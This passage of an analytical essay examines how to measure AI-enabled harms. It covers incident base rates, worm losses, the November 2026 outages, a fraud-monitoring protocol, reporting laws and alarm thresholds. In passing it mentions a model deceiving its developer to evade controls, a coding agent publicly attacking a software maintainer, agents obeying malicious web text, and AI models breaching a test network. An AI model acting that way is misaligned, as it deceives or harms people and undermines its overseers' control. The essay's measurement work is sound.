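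The rule also assumes that the rate is constant, so it can't rule out a recent rise. Going further back lowers the bound but relies on years when attackers had different tools. Adding other countries also increases the exposure, but the result depends on which ones. The count is no longer zero if the reference class includes Ukraine. Limiting the class to countries at peace excludes Ukraine, but then the bound is little guide to what would happen in a war.

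The Ukrainian attacks also provide a baseline for severity. In December 2015, 225,000 customers lost power for several hours after attackers had spent about six months studying the company's systems, according to Hunton. In July 2026, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimated that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, four orders of magnitude beyond any grid cyberattack on record. If the 2015 blackout lasted six hours and each customer was one person, customers lost 1.35 million person-hours of electricity. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

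An AI agent that cut the power to part of a city for an evening would therefore have a precedent in severity, and the 2016 malware would be at least a partial precedent for its autonomy. A week-long national blackout would have no precedent in either respect. GovAI found that the main obstacle to causing one is coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical skill. The coordination in the Hugging Face incident is therefore more worrying than the damage, though attacking a grid also takes knowledge of physical equipment.

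When no past attack is comparable in size, researchers can use another kind of event as a reference class. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) uses blackouts caused by hurricanes to examine the fear that a cyberattack on the grid would lead to widespread civil unrest. These blackouts can provide evidence of how people behave without electricity, but they can't be used to estimate how often hackers will cut it off.

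### Records and heavy tails

Even a process that never changes sets records. The first year of any series is a record by default. The second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third a one in three chance of being the highest so far, and so on. Over ten years the expected number of records is:

**1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9**

If a series has no trend, records become rarer as it gets longer, and only about four are expected in 30 years. Most counts of AI incidents are only a few years old, so they would produce frequent records even without a trend. Someone who follows 20 independent ten-year series without trends has an 88% chance of seeing at least one record this year (1 − 0.9²⁰).

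How far a new record exceeds the old one depends on the distribution. If the tallest of several hundred men is 196 cm, the next man to beat him will typically be a centimetre or two taller. Losses from worms are different, because worms grow exponentially until something stops them. In an invented example, a worm doubles every hour, and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping it before each doubling. One worm in eight then reaches eight times its starting size, and about one in 1,000 reaches 1,000 times. The next worm to beat any record has a 50% chance of being more than twice as large as the old record-holder, and about a 10% chance of being more than ten times as large.

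WannaCry and NotPetya fit this pattern. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and that NotPetya, less than two months later, caused about $10 billion. They also calculate by simple extrapolation that another 2 to 13 hours of spread would have raised WannaCry's damage to between $6 billion and $3 trillion. They consider the top of that range far too high, because defenders would have reacted and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. Their rough ceiling for a worm today is $150 billion, so the simple doubling rule overstates the chance of the largest losses.

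A worm that caused $40 billion in damage would be the most expensive ever, but it could be explained without AI, because under the doubling rule a quarter of new records would be at least that large. Who launched it would be more informative. Of the 17 major worms, 13 appeared by 2004, and less skilled hackers launched many of them. Major worms became rare as software makers improved filtering and patching, and the only two since 2009 came from states using leaked American hacking tools. A lone hacker who built a comparable worm today, including the means of breaking in, would be the first to do so since defences improved, even if the damage were modest. The precedents date from around 2000, when the task was much easier.

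The baseline for frequency is weak. Halstead and Righetti count two worms since 2009 that damaged data and cost at least $1 billion. From these, they estimate a 13% yearly chance of such a worm and expected damage on the order of $1 billion a year. With only two events in 17 years, the 95% range for the rate runs from about 0.01 to 0.42 a year. The two worms also aren't independent, because both used the same leaked tools, and counting them as one episode would halve the rate.

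Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. In a survey of 17 to 21 specialists and forecasters per round, the median respondent expected worms to cause $15 billion in damage in 2026 without further progress in AI. Halstead and Righetti found this implausible because it is more than ten times the historical average. The same respondents thought the chance of a $10 billion worm would rise about 3.5-fold if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kind of break-in code. Such an increase would take years to detect. If AI tripled a rate of 0.12 worms a year to 0.36, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing none in four years, and it would take more than eight years without a worm to rule out the higher rate.

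### The November 2026 outages

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes technology failures at seven large organisations between 11 and 17 November 2026. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on Wednesday the 11th. On Friday, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network caused the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems the following Monday, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems on Tuesday.

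The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". JPMorgan cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update.

Unrelated outages bunch together more often than most people expect. Suppose that major outages occur independently and average two a month.

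1. That is 24 a year, or 0.46 a week.
2. The chance of three or more in a particular calendar week is about 1.2%.
3. The chance that this happens in at least one of a year's 52 weeks is about 46%.

If the seven days can start on any day of the week, the chance rises to more than two in three. This is often the fairer calculation, because journalists choose the window after seeing the events. The seven November outages fall within seven days only if the count starts on a Wednesday. By calendar week, there were two in the first week and five in the second.

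Five major outages in a week is still too many for chance alone if the average is two a month, because the probability of such a week at some point in a year is under 1%. If the average is six a month, the probability rises to about one in two. The average depends on what counts as a major outage, and nobody has published a count under a fixed definition. A sign-in problem on Marriott's website might not have made national news a month earlier. As with the muggings in New York in 1976, each story may have lowered the threshold for reporting the next. Outages may also cluster more than independent events would, since many organisations share suppliers and install updates at similar times.

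The reference class also changed during the coverage. The version that Grantham-Philips and colleagues published on 19 November covered the past week. Six days later, the article covered the month and had added a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. An intrusion is a different kind of event from a failed update, so including it made the wave of outages look larger and more sinister, even though it wasn't an outage.

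A shared cause would be better evidence of a real cluster than closeness in time. Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents together when they have the same root cause and fall within a time window set in advance. WannaCry and NotPetya would qualify because both used the leaked tools. The November outages might qualify, depending on how broadly "root cause" is defined. Microsoft, Apple and the NSA all had trouble during or after changes to their systems, but such changes are so common that counting them as a shared root cause would group together a large share of all outages.

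The evidence for a link to AI is strongest in the NSA's case. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and an alert in October led to urgent calls for updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", including the NSA's. The agency, however, described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

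If Clayton is right, the outage may have been AI-caused without being AI-enabled, because nobody used AI to disrupt the network but the failure might have been avoided if AI had not helped to find the flaws. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects many more cases like this as AI agents discover flaws and companies rush to fix them. Organisations could test that prediction by checking their maintenance logs to see whether systems fail more often after emergency patches than after routine ones, and whether emergency patches have become more common. A full account would also subtract the break-ins the patches prevented, which are much harder to count than the outages.

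## What should be recorded in advance, and when should an alarm be raised?

The November outages were hard to judge because nobody had counted major outages under a fixed definition beforehand. Analysts can avoid this problem with other kinds of incident by agreeing on definitions, records and forecasts before the next surge. They also need to decide how much evidence should trigger a response, because waiting for certainty gives criminals more time and reacting to every jump wastes effort.

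### A protocol for one kind of fraud

Here is a seven-step protocol for monitoring voice-cloning fraud, applied to a country with 40 million adult bank customers. The country and all its numbers are invented.

1. The banks define an incident without mentioning AI: a customer sends money because a caller imitated somebody the customer knows. Several payments to one caller count as one incident. The exposure measure is the number of adult customers, which AI hardly affects.
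2. They keep the raw records, including the victim's own words, phone and payment data and any recordings, so that they can recode old cases later.
3. When they change the reporting form, they classify every case under both the old and the new definition for at least a year.
4. Each quarter, reviewers check a random sample of 400 cases for AI involvement, without knowing which quarter a case comes from. The banks mix in recordings of known origin to measure the reviewers' error rate.
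5. Each year, a survey asks 40,000 adults whether they lost money to phone fraud and whether they told their bank.
6. Before each quarter begins, the banks publish a forecast range for the number of reports.
7. They also publish what would count as escalation. One quarter above the range, after adjusting for changes in definition and reporting, is an alarm. Two in a row are an escalation.

Although the study is about voice cloning, the definition in the first step does not require a cloned voice. If it did, the count would depend on victims' guesses about whether a voice was cloned, and there would be few figures from before cloning became cheap. The banks can instead count all the fraud that cloning might increase and estimate AI's share separately.

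Which records to keep depends on the kind of incident. For incidents involving AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies retain activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agents used. Public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Without such records, nobody can later check whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or followed malicious text on a web page.

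The survey can't measure voice impersonation directly because its sample would include too few victims. Suppose banks receive 4,000 reports a quarter and one in four victims reports. That makes 64,000 victims a year, but only about 64 of them would be in the sample. If 2% of adults fall victim to phone fraud of any kind, the sample would include about 800 victims, enough for a rough estimate of how reporting is changing.

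The banks base the forecast on the number of reports in each of the last eight quarters: 3,800, 4,200, 3,500, 4,100, 4,600, 3,700, 4,300 and 3,800. The average is 4,000, or 100 per million customers, and the standard deviation is about 360. Allowing for the uncertainty from having only eight figures, the 90% range for the next quarter is about 3,270 to 4,730. A range that assumed independent events would be 3,900 to 4,100, and seven of the eight past quarters fall outside it.

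The next quarter brings 5,600 reports, 40% above average.

| | Reports |
|---|---|
| Received on a new form, which also covers faked voice messages | 5,600 |
| Of these, cases that meet the old definition | 5,000 |
| Adjusted for reporting, which rose from 25% to 30% of victims | about 4,170 |

The adjustment removes most of the surge, leaving a figure well within the range. The audit finds that AI's share of cases has risen from 30% to 45%, so the adjusted number of AI-enabled frauds has grown from 1,200 to about 1,880, while the number of other frauds has fallen from 2,800 to about 2,290. This looks mostly like AI-enabled fraud replacing other fraud. A bank that multiplied the 45% by all 5,600 unadjusted reports could have announced that AI voice fraud had more than doubled.

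However, the survey sampled 800 victims each year, so the true rise in the reporting rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points. If the rise were 0.6 points, the adjusted count would be about 4,880, which is above the range. The banks should therefore report the alarm as unresolved. They should also survey part of the sample every quarter, because an annual survey could deliver the adjustment months too late.

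### Reporting laws and the breaks they will create

New laws will supply some of the missing data, but each will also cause a series break when it takes effect.

The largest break in the incident data will probably come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which the US Congress passed in 2022. Covered organisations, such as utilities, will have to report substantial incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed the expected date reported in SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to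 report to CISA.

Suppose critical infrastructure companies suffer 1,000 reportable incidents a year and now report 20% of them voluntarily. If the mandate raises that to 80%, the count will rise from 200 to 800 with no increase in attacks. CISA also introduced a more detailed form on 9 November, so breakdowns by type of attack may change even before the mandate begins. The ransom reports should be especially useful, because leak sites leave out many of the victims who pay.

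Double counting and a changing definition could also distort the totals. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. Adding the agencies' counts would include the same incident more than once, unless the reports shared an identification number. Companies feared that the proposed definition would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. If CISA narrows the definition after a year or two, the count will fall for that reason alone.

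The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Reports may therefore arrive in two waves, neither of which would be evidence of more harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which an EU code of practice sets out for the companies that sign it. Both groups will have to interpret terms such as "serious harm to a person's health". Gomez and colleagues say developers have no measurable threshold for that term. If regulators later clarify the wording, the number of reports could change again.

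Gomez and colleagues describe the thresholds in California's SB 53, by contrast, as precise but very high: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't require developers to add up smaller harms with a common cause. If criminals used one model to steal $5 million from each of 1,000 companies, the losses would total $5 billion, but each theft would be far below the threshold. The law's only trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

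New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. A developer may therefore report an event to New York before it has finished investigating, so analysts should record whether a figure comes from first reports or revised ones. Neither law will provide a count of ordinary AI-enabled fraud, because the reports come from AI developers and concern much rarer events.

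The OECD's common reporting framework, a voluntary list of 29 criteria for describing AI incidents published in 2025, could make databases easier to combine. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC repository had only six data fields in common, and that neither contained enough information to judge severity. But a common form doesn't increase the number of people who submit reports. In May 2024, four named individuals had submitted about half of the AIID's 657 incidents, so its count could have been lower if one of them had submitted less.

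Reporting laws can also change how much harm occurs. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. A new law could therefore raise the number of recorded breaches while reducing the harm they cause, which is a good reason to keep running victim surveys after it takes effect.

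### What a reporting system can and can't measure

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices in designing a reporting system. Their main concern was learning from failures and holding companies accountable, but each choice also affects whether the reports can provide a base rate.

| Choice | Options | Consequence for a count |
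|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Fear of penalties can discourage reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, governments and others | Each group notices different incidents |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | A combined total can hide opposite trends |
| Stage of the risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses can outnumber harms many times over |
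| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary counts depend on willingness to report |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymous reports are harder to verify or match |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Visible results may encourage or deter later reports |

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is widely considered the best voluntary reporting system. It has received more than two million reports since 1975 and uncovered hazards that no other source revealed. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and removes names from the reports, so pilots can admit mistakes at little risk. But the reports can't show how often a mistake occurs, because nobody knows what share of pilots report theirs. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would be much more willing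 to take part.

Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of incidents goes unreported. One study found that aviation authorities receive reports of about 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Perfect reporting would raise that count by only about a tenth, so if the count doubled, most of the increase would have to come from more collisions. There is no comparable estimate for AI fraud.

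Near misses are valuable for prevention because there are so many of them. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If staff at such a hospital started reporting harmless incidents twice as often, 1,000 reports would become 1,820 even if no more patients were hurt. A database that accepts near misses should therefore publish them separately from incidents that caused harm.

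Who receives the reports also matters. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. Banks are therefore a sensible place to collect fraud reports. For many AI incidents, the closest company is the AI developer, which Gomez and colleagues say has the least incentive to report. They see this as a reason to make reporting mandatory.

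### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues designed their criteria to identify incidents that need an international response. An assessor goes through eight questions:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or a developer losing control? If so, it escalates immediately, even without confirmed harm.
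4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor considers them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Could irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or support) and "discard". The researchers tested the criteria on ten cases.

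| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | AI-assisted state espionage; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; a network of websites that planted pro-Kremlin disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
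| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; Israeli military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The deepfake case shows why the fourth question matters. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate two or three out of five for severity, but the researchers rated the whole pattern at four or five. SB 53 doesn't provide for combining incidents this way, but the EU requires financial companies to combine related technology failures.

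The ricin case is a bigger problem for these criteria. The assessors discarded it because nobody had confirmed that the suspect used AI, but investigators often don't know in the first days or weeks whether a suspect did. A fourth outcome, "undetermined", would keep such cases open without treating them as confirmed.

The test has other weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria and applied them themselves. They report that the deepfake and chatbot cases didn't reach level four in any single category on numerical scales, so escalating them required judging the combined harm. The ten cases also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose them to cover serious risks and left out ordinary incidents. Applying the criteria to 200 random entries from an incident database would show how many alarms the criteria would raise in normal use.

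Some harms never stop, so an alarm triggered by their presence would always be on. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. For these "standing conditions", Gomez and colleagues propose a method from finance, where companies compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The tolerance would have to be defined as either a rate or a number of people. If ChatGPT's users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, a limit on the number of affected people might trigger an alarm, but a limit on the rate would not.

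The proposal essentially applies the bank protocol to AI companies. It would also need shared definitions and continuous data, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that too few incidents have been recorded to set reliable baselines. Most of the relevant conversations are in the developers' private records.

### The dispute over waiting

Some officials think that waiting for incident statistics is too dangerous, because AI is improving faster than anyone can collect them. Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are strong evidence for this view. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better protected network.

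AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test network, which, unlike its earlier ones, had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its runs took a median of about 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to withstand AI models for much longer.

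A baseline from 2025 data covers attackers who didn't have these models. The FBI's complaint figures for 2026 won't appear until 2027, so anyone who waits for them before strengthening a network could be a year late.

But the AISI test doesn't provide an incident rate. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, but only for this network and these conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the models' cyber safeguards were off and a setup error gave the model a head start. The number of real attacks also depends on how many people have access to such models and want to use them for attacks.

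Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been warning about such attacks for months, and its statements show that a forecast can come before the evidence for it. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws.

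Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software designed to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

These statements can all be true. The rise in AI-assisted attacks could come from attackers using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, or it could be the beginning of what Horne predicted. To find out which, the NCSC could publish its usual number of incidents, a forecast range and the figure it would consider unprecedented. NCSC's *Cyber chief* is more specific about timing, predicting AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But "AI-powered" needs a definition too, or an attack that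 began with a chatbot-written email would fulfil the prediction.

The argument for waiting is that false alarms do damage. A company that rushes to install emergency patches can break its own systems, which may be what happened at the NSA. Money spent on detecting AI-written malware isn't available for replacing old software. People also gradually stop following warnings. If each false alarm made customers 10% less likely to follow the next one, four would cut compliance by about a third (0.9⁴ ≈ 66%).

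This argument is weak when the recommended response is worth doing anyway. The NCSC mostly advises organisations to get the basics right, and fixing familiar weaknesses makes them safer whether or not AI attacks are increasing. The argument is much stronger against expensive measures that make sense only if the threat has grown.

### Setting the threshold

The disagreement is partly about how likely a real rise is and partly about the cost of each mistake. Suppose that responding to a false alarm costs *F*, and that failing to respond to a real rise costs *M*, after subtracting what the response would have cost. If the probability of a real rise is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F* from false alarms, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M* from missed rises. Acting is better when:

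***p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)**

The banks in the invented example could consider three responses to voice fraud:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed rise | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a warning in the banking app | £0.1 million | £4.9 million | 2% |
| Hold unusual payments for a day | £1.5 million | £8.5 million | 15% |
| Phone every customer before a large payment to a new recipient | £14 million | £6 million | 70% |

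So there is no single correct threshold. A level of evidence that justifies a warning may be far too weak to justify phoning everyone.

The banks also have to turn the count into a probability. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 10% chance that fraud has risen by a quarter, to 5,000 reports, and a 90% chance that it hasn't changed. A count above 4,730 would occur about 75% of the time if fraud had risen and 5% of the time if it hadn't. After one such quarter, the probability of a real rise is:

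**(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 63%**

That is enough to hold payments but not to phone everyone. If the two quarters' random errors are independent, a second quarter above the range would raise the probability to about 96%, which would justify the calls. If the first quarter is within the range instead, the probability falls to about 3%, which still justifies the warning in the app.

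Waiting for a second consecutive quarter above the range greatly reduces false alarms. If fraud never changes, the chance of at least one quarter above the range in a year is about 19%, but the chance of two in a row is under 1%. Waiting also delays the alarm by three months. If fraud has risen by 25% and only one victim in four reports it, another 4,000 people will lose money in that time.

Evidence about AI's capabilities affects the starting probability. If a test as striking as AISI's showed that cheap software could imitate relatives convincingly in live calls, the banks might raise their starting probability from 10% to 30%. A single quarter above the range would then raise it to about 87%, high enough to begin the phone calls three months earlier. A quarter within the range would lower it to about 10%, too low to justify holding payments. The banks could therefore take the test seriously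 without treating it as proof that fraud had risen.

The starting probability is a judgement, and someone who sells fraud detection may choose a higher one than someone who buys it. Publishing it in advance, along with the costs, would at least stop either of them from changing it after seeing the count.
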